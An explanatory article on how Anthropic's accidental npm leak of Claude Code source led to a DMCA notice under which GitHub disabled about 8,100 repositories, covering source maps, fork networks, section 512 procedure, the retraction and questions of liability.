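# Anthropic's DMCA takedowns of leaked Claude Code copies on GitHub

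## The leak of Claude Code and how a copyright takedown works

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic, a US AI company, accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its tool for writing software with AI. People put copies on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, and GitHub blocked access to about 8,100 projects. Many of them contained none of the leaked code. Within about a day Anthropic reduced its request to 97 projects. Meanwhile a developer had used AI tools to rewrite the program in another programming language, and that version stayed online.

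### A closed program with a public repository

Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, usually in a terminal, a window for typing commands. The user asks in ordinary language for something such as a new feature or a bug fix. The program sends the request to one of Anthropic's Claude models, which run on remote servers, and carries out the steps the model proposes. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026), a study of add-ons for the tool, says it can read code, edit files, run commands and connect to other development tools. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic accidentally exposes Claude Code source code in npm packaging error* (2026) describes it as essentially an AI coding agent in a command-line wrapper.

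Developers call the software wrapped around a model the "harness". Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the harness instructs the model how to use other software and provides guardrails on its behaviour, and that at least some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness rather than the model. The leak exposed the harness but not the model's weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training and are needed to run it.

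Claude Code is closed-source software, as Teiss' *Anthropic accidentally leaks Claude Code source via packaging error* notes. Anthropic distributes the finished program but not its source code, the text that its programmers work on. The company also maintains a public GitHub project named claude-code, which holds a short introduction to the tool, a log of changes, example plugins and scripts, and a forum for problem reports. Lazzaroni's *Claude Code* (2026) describes one such report from November 2026, in which a user complained that the tool had passed a private e-mail address to websites. Before the leak, copies of this public project did not include the tool's source code.

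### How the source got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers install and update JavaScript packages. On 31 March it uploaded release 2.1.88. (*Inside Claude Code*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, dates the upload to 30 March. A late-evening release in California would explain the difference.) Alongside the program, the package contained a 59.8 MB source map named cli.js.map.

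Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Before a release, a tool called a bundler converts the TypeScript into plain JavaScript, merges thousands of files into one, and strips out comments, spacing and meaningful names. The resulting file runs the same way, but people can barely understand it. When the program crashes, the error message gives a position in this compressed file, which is little help to a programmer. A source map solves this problem by linking each position in the compressed file to a line in the original code.

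For this purpose the map needs only a table of positions and a list of file names, but many maps also include the original files' text. A source map is a structured text file. Its "sources" list gives the path of each original file, and its "sourcesContent" list can hold the complete text of each. If the first path is src/login.ts, the first text is everything the programmer wrote in that file. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), a paper on the security lessons of the leak, classes a map with positions alone as a minor leak, while a map with its "sourcesContent" filled in discloses the whole source.

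Recovering the program from such a file requires no decryption. ecosyste.ms' *Claude Code Sourcecodes* (2026), a catalogue entry for one recovered copy, preserves a description by the person who made it. They downloaded the npm package, opened cli.js.map, extracted each text from "sourcesContent", and wrote it to a file in an ordinary folder tree. They warned that the tree may not match Anthropic's internal project one to one, since file boundaries and generated files can differ. The tree also lacks the history of who changed what, which a source map does not record.

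Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, a JavaScript toolkit it owns, and Bun produces source maps unless a developer switches them off. A single line in a settings file would have kept the map out of the package, and Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* attributes the leak to the absence of that line. Xie is probably wrong to add a second cause, a known bug in Bun that put source maps in finished products. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affected a development server for websites, which Claude Code does not use, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026). Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, also denied any connection with Bun in a reply quoted in huizhou92's *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source*.

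In Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, an Anthropic spokesperson attributed the leak to "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, suggested to Nolan that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If the denial is right, the normal release procedure let the file through. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic withdrew that version.

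Xie reports that the source code contained addresses of internal databases. This does not contradict Anthropic's statement about credentials, because an address is not a password, but it does mean the files contained more than program logic.

### From one post to the first copies

Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, found the map and announced it on X. OODA Loop's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* reports that the post went up by 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time and included a direct download link. Shou wrote that the code had "leaked via a map file in their npm registry". According to ForkLog, a news site, the post drew more than 30 million views.

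Most reports give the size of the leak as about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. The map listed 4,756 files because it also included outside software components that Claude Code relies on. According to ShiZhen AI's *Claude Code source map leak exposes 1,900+ files and hidden features*, 2,850 of the files, about 60%, belonged to those components and 1,906 were Anthropic's own. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* also gives the figure of 1,906.

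Reports disagree about where the readable source was. Axios and InfoQ (2026) say that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, while Xie and Trend Micro say that the source was inside the map. The catalogued copy is strong evidence that the map contained the source, because its maker found full text for all 4,756 entries and rebuilt the tree from the npm package alone.

An archive may well have existed too. Trend Micro mentions a publicly accessible storage location as well as the embedded text, and Penligent, a security vendor, cites public posts that gave the path of a zip file on Cloudflare's storage service. It remains unresolved how the archive became public and whether the map referred to it. The embedded text matters more to the attempt to contain the leak, because Anthropic could close an archive on its own storage at any time but could not recall a package from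 the machines of people who had already installed it.

*Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic promptly removed release 2.1.88 from npm. The code was already on GitHub by then. heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* reported that a complete snapshot appeared there shortly after Shou's post. The copy in the ecosyste.ms catalogue dates from 7:46 a.m. Eastern time, less than three and a half hours after the latest time OODA Loop gives for the post. The person who made that copy had also uploaded the original npm package, so anyone could repeat the extraction.

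It is unclear how widely the copies had spread before Anthropic acted. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a chronology by a competitor of Anthropic, reports that other users made 82,000 copies of the main copy on GitHub. *Inside Claude Code* puts the number at more than 40,000. Both figures are far higher than the roughly 8,100 projects in the group that GitHub disabled, and some of the counts may have included copies of a rewritten version. Some projects that advertised the leak did not contain it. Trend Micro found 104 GitHub projects created under related keywords within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware.

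### Repositories, forks and networks

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their change history under one address. A user who wants to work on someone else's project can fork it. GitHub then creates a copy under the user's own account and records a link to the original, which is called the parent repository. Forks can also be forked, and a repository and all the forks linked to it, directly or through other forks, make up a fork network.

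Suppose Ana publishes a program for storing recipes in repository A. Ben forks it to create B, and Carla forks Ben's version to create C. A is the parent of B, B is the parent of C, and the three form one network. Ben then adds a file he took from his employer without permission. The file is only in B, because changes do not pass between forks unless an owner brings them in. Dan, a stranger to all three, downloads Ben's files to a laptop and uploads them to GitHub as a new project, D. Repository D contains the stolen file, but GitHub has no record that D came from B, so D is outside the network.

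If the employer has the whole network removed, Ana and Carla lose harmless repositories while Dan's copy stays up. Membership of a network shows where a repository came from, but it is weak evidence of what the repository contains today. The case is different when the original repository contained stolen material from its first day, because each fork starts with everything its parent contained when the fork was made.

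Both patterns occurred with Claude Code. The catalogued copy was a new repository like Dan's, because its maker had built it from the npm package instead of forking an existing repository. It later had nine forks. Developers had also forked Anthropic's public claude-code repository for ordinary reasons.

### The bargain in section 512

A copyright owner can sue the person who posted a copy, but lawsuits are slow and the person may be anonymous or live abroad, so the owner often prefers to go to the website. Section 512 of the US copyright statute, which the DMCA added, sets the terms on which a website has to respond.

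Section 512(c) gives hosts such as GitHub a safe harbour, which protects them from damages for infringing material that users store on their systems. Without it, GitHub would risk liability for whatever its users upload, and its guide to the DMCA puts the possible damages at up to $150,000 for a single claim of infringement. To keep the protection, a host must not know of the infringement, or must act quickly once it does. It must not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. It must also appoint an agent to receive complaints and have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. When it receives a valid takedown notice, it must remove the material or disable access to it "expeditiously", which the statute does not define in hours or days. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*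 calls the arrangement a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. It also notes that hosts have no duty to monitor their services for infringement, which leaves copyright owners to find the copies.

The statute, which GovInfo publishes in its official text, requires a notice to be in writing and to include, in substance, six things:

- the physical or electronic signature of a person with authority to act for the copyright owner;
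- the identity of the copyrighted work, or a representative list if one notice covers several works on the same site;
- the identity of the material that the host is to remove, with enough information for the host to find it;
- contact details for the sender;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, nor the owner's agent, nor the law permits the use;
- a statement that the information in the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

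GitHub's guide says simply that senders make notices under penalty of perjury, but in the statute that penalty applies only to the sender's claim to be authorized to act for the owner. The claim that a repository infringes requires a good-faith belief, though a separate provision makes senders liable for knowingly false claims. The third item on the list, identifying the material, is difficult when there are thousands of forks, because the owner must either examine each one or find a way to describe them together. GitHub has its own rule for that situation, and Anthropic relied on it.

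A notice that substantially includes these elements puts the host under immediate pressure to act; otherwise, it does not count as evidence that the host knew of the infringement. No judge reviews the notice first, and GitHub says it does little more than check that a notice meets the minimum requirements, leaving the merits to the parties and their lawyers. GitHub says owners should investigate before sending a notice, including whether the copy might be fair use, the exception in US law that permits some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching.

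GitHub's response depends on how much of a repository the sender claims infringes. GitHub cannot disable individual files. If the sender objects to only some files, GitHub gives the repository's owner about one business day to delete or change them, and disables the whole repository if the owner does not. If the sender claims that the entire contents infringe, GitHub disables the repository immediately. In either case, GitHub publishes the notice in a public repository with personal details redacted, which is why outsiders could read Anthropic's notice.

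### The counter notice

The user can contest a removal after it happens. A host that disables material in good faith is not liable to the user for doing so, provided it promptly tells the user and accepts a counter notice. In this signed statement, the user identifies the material and its former location, and declares a good-faith belief that the host removed it through mistake or misidentification. Because the penalty of perjury covers that belief, the user swears to more than the sender of the original notice did.

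The user must also give a name, address and telephone number, and must accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* says that for a user outside the United States, this means the court of any district in which the host may be found. A developer whose harmless fork was taken down risks little beyond a loss of privacy by meeting these conditions, but someone who knowingly posted leaked code would be giving the copyright owner the contact details and consent to jurisdiction needed for a lawsuit.

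GitHub passes the counter notice to the owner. The host must then restore the material between ten and fourteen business days after it received the counter notice, unless it first learns that the owner has gone to court for an order against the user. (GitHub's guide gives the period as "10-14 days", without the word "business".) An owner who wants to be sure of keeping the material down therefore needs to go to court within ten business days. If GitHub had received a counter notice on Wednesday 1 April 2026, the day after the leak, it would have had to restore the repository between 15 and 21 April, so even a user with a perfect case would have been without it for at least two weeks.

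Only the sender can shorten the wait. A copyright owner may retract all or part of a notice at any time, and the host then has no reason to keep the material disabled. An owner who receives a counter notice and does not retract must either sue the user who filed it or let the repository be restored.

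## How one notice disabled 8,100 repositories

Anthropic sent its takedown notice against nirholas/claude-code, a repository displaying the leaked source, on 31 March 2026, the day of the leak. Anthropic's intellectual property counsel claimed that the entire repository infringed, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026). The notice also listed 96 forks. GitHub published the notice with a note that it had acted against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories" (PCMag, excerpted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*).

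Anthropic had therefore identified 97 of the roughly 8,100 repositories that GitHub disabled, or 1.2%. GitHub disabled the other 8,000 or so under its rule for large fork networks. More than 1.2% of the repositories may have held leaked code, because people were still making forks that day.

### GitHub's rule for forks

GitHub usually gives a repository's owner one business day to make changes, but not when a claim covers the whole repository, because the owner could comply only by deleting everything in it. When such a claim extends to a fork network, the owner of a fork that the notice doesn't name may learn of the notice only after the fork has gone offline.

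Until 2014, disabling one repository automatically disabled every parent and fork in its network, according to GitHub's blog post *A Better DMCA Process* (16 October 2014). GitHub had come to think this unfair because many forks differ significantly from their parents. It announced that copyright owners would have to investigate forks and report each one explicitly. If an owner left some out, GitHub would split the network and keep the unnamed forks online.

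The current policy keeps that principle. GitHub reasons that forks belong to different users, who may have changed the code considerably or may be using it under a licence or as fair use. It expects the copyright owner, not GitHub, to investigate forks. The 2014 post contains no exceptions, but GitHub now has two. Since March 2021, it has added a standard note to published notices processed under the active-forking exception.

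That exception covers forks created after the sender submits a notice. Suppose a company finds its stolen program in a repository with 40 forks and lists all 40 in its notice. By the time someone at GitHub reads it, there are 45. Under the ordinary rule, the five new forks would stay up and the company would have to send another notice, while more forks appeared. Under the exception, GitHub will disable all 45 if the company listed every fork that existed when it sent the notice and has a valid claim against the full repository. GitHub assumes that the new forks have the same contents as the older ones.

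The large-network exception applies to networks of more than 100 repositories, which a sender would struggle to review in full. The sender can review a sample of the forks and declare, in a sentence GitHub supplies, a belief that "all or most" of them infringe as much as the parent does. GitHub then "may consider" disabling the entire network but is not required to. PiunikaWeb reported that the network in the March 2026 notice was larger than 100 repositories and that Anthropic claimed most of the forks infringed as much as the parent, which matches this exception.

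A practical argument for such a rule is that checking 8,100 forks at five minutes each would take one person 675 hours, or about 17 working weeks. A leak would have spread far beyond GitHub by then. If senders could act only on forks they had already checked, they would also leave most of a network of real copies online.

A sender who believes that 60% of the forks infringe can honestly declare that most of them do, and GitHub may then disable the other 40% as well, which would be 3,240 repositories in a network of 8,100. GitHub's policy also doesn't set a minimum number of forks to review or a method of choosing them.

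The statute also probably does not require a host to disable every fork of a repository in response to one notice. Section 512 lets the sender provide a representative list of the copyrighted works, but not of the infringing material, which the sender must identify. A copyright owner could reply that GitHub records every fork and can find them all from the parent's address. That record would locate the forks, but it would not show which ones contain the leaked files.

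### Anthropic's notices of March 2025

Anthropic had used the large-network declaration before. In February 2025, Anthropic exposed an early version of Claude Code, and developers posted code extracted from it. Anthropic then sent GitHub two notices, which GitHub filed under 10 March 2025.

In one of them, Anthropic (2025) asked for the removal of dnakov/claude-code. On its form, GitHub asks senders whether they have searched for forks and reminds them that each fork is a distinct repository they must identify separately. Anthropic answered with GitHub's standard sentence and a list of 189 forks. GitHub disabled 438 repositories, including the parent repository.

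Anthropic (2025) directed the other notice at mandeep511/OpenAGI. The project's introduction described it as a coding assistant built from TypeScript code extracted from the official Claude Code package, with the login requirement removed. Anthropic listed 11 forks, and GitHub disabled 15 repositories, again counting the parent. Anthropic included the standard sentence in this notice too, although the network was far below the 100-repository threshold. GitHub instead applied the active-forking exception, noting that Anthropic had identified all the forks it knew of. The three extra repositories were presumably forks made after Anthropic drew up its list.

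| Date of notice | Repository named | Forks listed | Repositories disabled | Share that Anthropic identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | dnakov/claude-code | 189 | 438 | 43% |
| 10 March 2025 | mandeep511/OpenAGI | 11 | 15 | 80% |
| 31 March 2026 | nirholas/claude-code | 96 | about 8,100 | 1.2% |

The two 2025 networks were separate, although five of the 11 accounts on the OpenAGI list also appear on the longer dnakov list. Anthropic needed a notice for each network because GitHub's record of forks, not the code itself, determines what a takedown covers.

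Both published notices were second attempts. On each form, Anthropic ticked a box confirming that it had revised the notice after GitHub's Trust & Safety team asked for changes. GitHub's staff therefore do send some notices back, but the forms do not record what was wrong with the earlier versions.

Anthropic gave the address of its own public repository, anthropics/claude-code, as the location of its original work. In the OpenAGI notice, it added that this repository had contained more files when it was first created. A reviewer who followed the link in March 2025 to compare a fork with the original would probably not have found the files that Anthropic accused others of copying.

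The form requires a broader oath than the statute does. The sender swears under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act for the owner and that the notice is accurate, and GitHub's policy extends the oath to the sentence about representative forks. This gives a careful sender a reason to check, but it does little to prevent an honest mistake, because the sentence states what the sender believes.

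The belief was reasonable for dnakov/claude-code. GitHub called that repository the parent in its note, and if the whole network originated there, every fork made after the extracted code was added began with a copy of that code. Some owners had renamed their forks, for instance to gemini-code or dune-cli, which suggests they planned to build something different, but they would still have started from Anthropic's files. The 248 repositories Anthropic had not listed were probably much like the 190 it had listed.

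Anthropic also used the sentence in the OpenAGI notice, where it served no purpose, which suggests that the company treated it as standard wording. In 2026, Anthropic made the same declaration about a network with a very different origin.

### A leaked copy inside Anthropic's own network

Anthropic later said in a statement carried by ForkLog that the repositories in its notice belonged to a fork network connected to its own public Claude Code repository. This means nirholas/claude-code was a fork, either of anthropics/claude-code or of another fork of it.

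In a few clicks, a user can fork Anthropic's public repository and upload the leaked source to the fork. Anyone who then forks that copy gets the leaked files, and GitHub adds the new fork to the same network as every other fork of Anthropic's repository. Anthropic has not said whether nirholas/claude-code was created in exactly this way, but any method that began with a fork would have put it in the same network.

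In the earlier example of the recipe program, nirholas/claude-code corresponds to Ben's repository B. Forks of B made after Ben added the stolen file contain that file, but Ana's original and other forks made directly from it do not. The network GitHub disabled contained both repositories with the file and repositories without it. Anthropic's public repository had existed since at least March 2025, so people had been making ordinary forks of it for more than a year before the leak. GitHub disabled these too. PiunikaWeb reports that one belonged to a developer who had only edited a skill (a set of instructions for the tool).

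The standard sentence is ambiguous here. A sender who declares that most of "the forks" infringe as much as "the parent repository" would naturally mean the repository named in the notice and the forks made from it. The declaration was probably true of the forks of nirholas/claude-code. But GitHub applied it to every repository linked to nirholas/claude-code in any direction, including those the leaked copy descended from and all their other forks. The original repository in that network very likely belonged to Anthropic, so it could not infringe Anthropic's copyright.

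A random sample of 96 forks from the whole network would almost certainly have revealed Anthropic's mistake. Suppose Anthropic reviewed only the 96 forks it listed, and all of them held leaked code. If it had picked them at random, and only a tenth of the network had been harmless, the chance of missing every harmless fork would have been about 1 in 25,000. Anthropic more likely took its list from the forks of nirholas/claude-code, so it could not have used them to judge the rest of the network.

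Anthropic could have avoided the error by looking at the top of the repository's page, where GitHub displays the parent's name under a fork's name. Its counsel had an obvious reason to hurry, but the declaration concerned "all or most" of a network, and checking where that network began would have taken less time than compiling 96 addresses.

### What GitHub could have seen before acting

GitHub had better information than Anthropic because it records which repository each fork came from. It could see that nirholas/claude-code was in the same network as a repository Anthropic owned, and that the notice listed 96 forks in a network of about 8,100 repositories. It also knew when each fork was made. A fork made before 31 March could not have started with the leaked files, although its owner could have added them later.

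GitHub could also have run a more precise check by searching the network for some of the leaked files. Git, the software GitHub uses to store project histories, gives each file an identifier calculated from its contents, so identical files have the same identifier in every repository. Searching for these identifiers would have missed altered copies, but it would have separated most untouched copies from forks that had never contained the leak.

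GitHub could also have limited the takedown to one branch of the network. In 2014 it promised to split networks so that forks not named in a notice could stay online. The same approach would have let it disable nirholas/claude-code and the forks made from it while leaving Anthropic's repository and its other forks online.

The law did not require any of this, but the safe harbour gives GitHub little reason to question a notice, since ignoring a valid one is riskier for the company than disabling too much in good faith. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* has a section headed "GitHub Isn't The Judge". On that view, Anthropic had made the declaration the policy requires and was responsible for its accuracy.

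That defence is only partly convincing, because checking the origin of a network does not involve judging a legal claim. GitHub also examines other requests more closely than its guide suggests. When it finds that only some of the addresses in a notice lead to infringing material, it replaces the others with the word "invalid" before publishing the notice. It goes further when a notice claims that a project breaks copy protection or another technical lock on copyrighted material. Technical and legal experts review the claim, GitHub contacts the repository's owner before disabling anything, and it leaves the code online if it cannot decide whether the claim is valid.

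Those claims are rarer and often harder to assess, which may justify the extra work. Still, disabling 8,100 repositories at once is more drastic than most single takedowns, and GitHub's policy allowed it to refuse. On its transparency site, GitHub describes the policy as protecting developers from "overreaching and ambiguous takedown requests". Anthropic's notice was ambiguous about which forks it covered, and GitHub chose the broadest reading. GitHub has continued to act against whole networks. Van der Sar reports in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* that a notice about four files affected more than 100,000 repositories in November 2026.

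### One notice, not 8,100

Some writers mistook the number of repositories for the number of notices. In *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, on the intellectual property blog IPKat, Jenkins (2026) wrote that Anthropic had submitted 8,100 notices, but later in the post correctly gave 8,100 as the number of repositories. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* repeats the mistaken figure, citing IPKat. GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* makes the same error in its headline, but its text refers to a single takedown request.

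GitHub's own note shows that it disabled one network of repositories in response to one notice. It is also implausible that GitHub received 8,100 separate notices. It processed 2,661 takedown notices in all of 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, so 8,100 would have been about three years' worth in a day.

GitHub sends affected users a link to the takedown notice, so thousands of developers could each receive a message about it on the same day. It looked to them as though Anthropic had pursued each one individually.

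Anthropic alleged infringement in 97 specific repositories and made one general statement about the rest. If it had sent 8,100 notices, it would have accused each developer by name and sworn to each accusation. The general statement was careless, but that is a different fault from making thousands of separate false claims.

A related error is to count every repository in the network as a leaked copy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* does this when it repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had "8,000 copies and adaptations" of the source code taken down. Anthropic abandoned that claim within about a day, when it cut its request back to the 97 repositories it had named.

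### The reports of 41,500 and 82,000 forks

Several accounts of the leak give fork counts far above 8,100. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* reports more than 41,500 forks by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. Live in the Future's *Anthropic Trained on Everyone's Copyright* reports 82,000 forks and 84,000 stars (user bookmarks) before Anthropic could react. Both articles also report that GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories in the fork network, but neither explains why its fork count is so much higher.

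These figures cannot all describe the same network. The network of nirholas/claude-code included all its forks and all forks of those forks. If people had made 82,000 forks before GitHub acted, GitHub would have found at least 82,001 repositories in the network, about ten times as many as it reported. Even 41,500 forks would have made the network about five times the reported size. Forks made later cannot explain the gap, because users cannot fork a disabled repository. Neither can forks of Anthropic's public repository, because GitHub had already counted them as part of the same network.

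The higher counts must therefore include repositories outside that network, unless they are wrong. They may refer to another leaked copy, which someone uploaded as a new repository and others then forked. In that case, the notice never covered the largest collection of leaked copies on GitHub. Alternatively, someone may have added up the forks of several repositories.

The most likely explanation is that the counts belong to a rewritten version of Claude Code. Jenkins reports that the best-known rewrite, Claw-Code, collected about 100,000 bookmarks, which is close to the 84,000 stars in Live in the Future's account. A reporter who looked up the most popular Claude Code repository after the leak could easily have found the rewrite and mistaken its forks for copies of the original source. But neither article names the repository its figure came from, so this is a guess, and the counts cannot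 be reconciled with confidence. Of the three figures, only GitHub's 8,100 has a known repository, a known network and a clear statement of what was counted.

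## The legitimate forks that were disabled, and Anthropic's retraction

Theo Browne, a developer known online as Theo or t3.gg, had a fork of Anthropic's public claude-code repository. According to PiunikaWeb, his only change was an edit to a skill, made in a pull request (a proposed change to the original project). The fork contained none of the leaked source, but GitHub disabled it with the rest of the network.

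Two other developers described similar takedowns on X. Danila Poyarkov had only forked the public repository. Daniel San received an email from GitHub about a fork that held only skills, examples and documentation, which is roughly what Anthropic's public repository holds. Outsiders could not open the disabled forks to check the developers' descriptions, but Anthropic's staff soon acknowledged that the takedown had hit legitimate forks.

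Nobody appears to have published a count of the legitimate forks that were disabled. There were at most about 8,000, the number of disabled repositories Anthropic had not listed, but some of those were forks of the leaked copy made after Anthropic drew up its list.

When GitHub removes a project, it posts a link to the takedown notice in its place, so a visitor to Browne's fork would have found an accusation of copyright infringement. Under its *DMCA Takedown Policy*, GitHub may also, at its sole discretion, close the accounts of users who infringe repeatedly. GitHub does not promise in the policy to disregard a notice that the sender later withdraws.

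### From the complaints to the retraction

Anthropic sent its notice on Tuesday 31 March. PiunikaWeb reported the takedown on 1 April as a removal of leaked copies, then updated its article the same day to add the complaints about legitimate forks. By 1:03 that afternoon, readers were commenting on Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), whose headline still described all the repositories as copies of the program.

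Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, responded to the complaints by saying, "This was not intentional, we've been working with GitHub to fix it." He added that things should now be better. Thariq Shihipar, who also works on Claude Code, attributed the takedowns to a communication mistake. That could mean a misunderstanding inside Anthropic, between engineers who knew the public repository and the lawyers who prepared the notice, or equally one between Anthropic and GitHub over what the notice should cover.

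Anthropic then withdrew most of the notice. PCMag, as excerpted by APH Networks, describes a partial retraction that left one repository and 96 fork addresses, matching the 97 repositories Anthropic had originally named. Landymore, in *Anthropic Suddenly Cares Intensely About Intellectual Property*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that puts the remaining number at 96, presumably because it omits the parent repository. GitHub restored the other repositories.

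GitHub publishes retractions in the same place as takedown notices. Press accounts of Anthropic's retraction give its scope but not its wording, so it is unclear whether Anthropic explained the error to GitHub or only narrowed its claim.

The length of the outage is also uncertain. Jenkins, writing at the end of April, says that Anthropic narrowed its request "within hours". PiunikaWeb published Cherny's reply in an update dated 2 April. The leak became public early on 31 March, so no fork could have been offline for much more than two days when Cherny replied, and most were probably back within one day. A developer who relied on a counter notice instead would have waited until at least 15 April for their fork to be restored.

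Like the takedown, the retraction did not separate copies of the leaked source from legitimate forks. If someone had forked nirholas/claude-code an hour after Anthropic compiled its list, that fork would have contained the leaked source, yet the withdrawal would have covered it along with Browne's. Separating the two kinds would have required sorting about 8,000 repositories while developers complained in public. Anthropic in effect gave up its claim to some real copies in order to free the harmless forks quickly.

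### Who was to blame

Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the episode abuse of the DMCA. He said filing a takedown "for something that breaks no copyright" was neither acceptable nor legal.

Orosz was right that these forks did not infringe Anthropic's copyright. They contained Anthropic's work, but GitHub's terms of service allow any user to fork a public repository, and Anthropic accepted those terms when it published claude-code there. GitHub reminds senders of takedown notices that a complaint "carries real consequences for real people", and wants them to confirm that they have investigated each fork they name. Anthropic had less excuse than most senders for misjudging the forks, because it had intellectual property counsel to investigate them and they came from its own repository.

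Anthropic's best defence is that it had nothing to gain from disabling legitimate forks. People who fork claude-code mostly use the tool or write extensions for it, and disabling their forks did nothing to contain the leak. There is also no public evidence that any of the 97 repositories Anthropic named was harmless. The documented mistakes all came from extending the takedown to the whole fork network, which Anthropic reversed soon after the complaints began.

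Anthropic could also point to the wording of its March 2025 notice against the OpenAGI project. After GitHub's standard sentence about "all or most of the forks", Anthropic added a claim that "the entire repositories reported as forks" infringed. This most naturally refers to the forks on the attached list, which suggests that whoever prepared the notice took the standard sentence to be about listed forks.

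But the sentence is meant to let GitHub disable forks that the sender has not listed, and Anthropic had already seen this happen in March 2025, when the takedown of dnakov/claude-code disabled many more forks than the notice listed. Anthropic's explanation that the 2026 takedown reached further than it intended is believable as to scale, but the company had asked for the takedown of forks it had not checked.

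GitHub holds that only the copyright owner knows what it owns and whom it has licensed. The same file can be infringing in one account and permitted in another, and GitHub's staff usually can't tell which from the code. GitHub can also fairly say that its practice of publishing notices helped people discover the error, since each affected developer could read what Anthropic had claimed. GitHub's defence would be stronger if the mistake had been about a private licence, but it was about the origin of the fork network, which GitHub had on record.

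Other critics blame the statute. In Pluralistic's *It's extremely good that Claude's source-code leaked*, the writer Cory Doctorow argues that section 512 lets people remove material from the internet without any evidence. Doctorow exaggerates when he says Anthropic sent complaints "by the thousands", but he is right that the law gives hosts a strong incentive to comply. That incentive does not fully explain GitHub's decision, because the statute was the same in 2014, when GitHub promised to leave unnamed forks online. GitHub itself later chose to make an exception for large networks.

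Anthropic bears the larger share of the blame. Without its declaration, GitHub's ordinary rule would have kept the unlisted forks online, and Anthropic swore that it had reviewed a representative number of them. GitHub is also to blame because it had discretion to refuse and did not. Jenkins reports that developers have proposed making senders pay a refundable deposit with each notice. If senders lost the deposit when a notice proved wrong, carelessness would cost them money, which it seldom does under current law.

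### Liability for a false notice

Section 512(f) of the copyright statute makes the sender of a takedown notice liable if it "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes and a host removes the material as a result. The host and the person whose material it removed can both recover damages and legal fees, so GitHub would also have a potential claim against Anthropic.

"Knowingly" is the hard part to prove. Anthropic and GitHub are both headquartered in San Francisco, so a lawsuit would most likely fall under the law of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), a website operator had advertised full-length films for download, and the film studios' association had the site taken down without trying to download any. The operator argued that a reasonable investigation would have shown there were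 no films. The court held that the law requires only an honest belief, so the sender of a takedown notice is not liable for an honest mistake, even an unreasonable one.

The same court developed this rule in *Lenz v. Universal*. In 2007, Stephanie Lenz uploaded a 29-second video of her young son dancing to a Prince song, and the music company Universal had YouTube remove it. Lenz sued under section 512(f). In a 2015 decision, amended in 2016, the court ruled that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. If the owner does so and honestly concludes that the use is unlawful, a court will not replace that conclusion with its own, even if the owner's reasoning was poor.

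The judges left two ways to hold a sender liable. The first is to show that the owner never formed the belief it claims to have held. The second is to show wilful blindness, meaning that the owner thought it highly probable that the material was lawful and deliberately avoided finding out. Lenz could not proceed on wilful blindness because she had no evidence that Universal suspected the video was lawful. The parties settled in 2018, before a trial on the remaining question of what Universal had believed.

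In an earlier case over leaked company material, the sender of the takedown notices lost. In 2003 Diebold, a voting machine maker, sent notices against copies of internal emails that discussed flaws in its products. Doctorow recounts how the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supplied free lawyers to the Online Policy Group, one of the organisations that fought back. A federal trial court found Diebold liable in 2004, and the company paid $125,000. But the judge had asked whether Diebold should have known, with reasonable care, that its claims were false, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a reasonableness test in *Rossi* two months later. Anthropic would be in serious difficulty under the Diebold test, because a fork's parent appears at the top of its page, but overlooking it is a defence under *Rossi* and *Lenz*.

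### The sworn sentence about the forks

The two halves of GitHub's standard sentence would fare differently in court. In the second, the sender declares a belief that "all or most of the forks" infringe as much as the parent. If Anthropic's counsel meant the forks of nirholas/claude-code, the belief was honest and probably correct. If counsel meant the whole network, the belief was honest unless they knew or strongly suspected what the network contained. Anthropic could add that "all or most" does not accuse any particular fork. A developer such as Browne would reply that his fork went offline because of that sentence, whether or not it named him.

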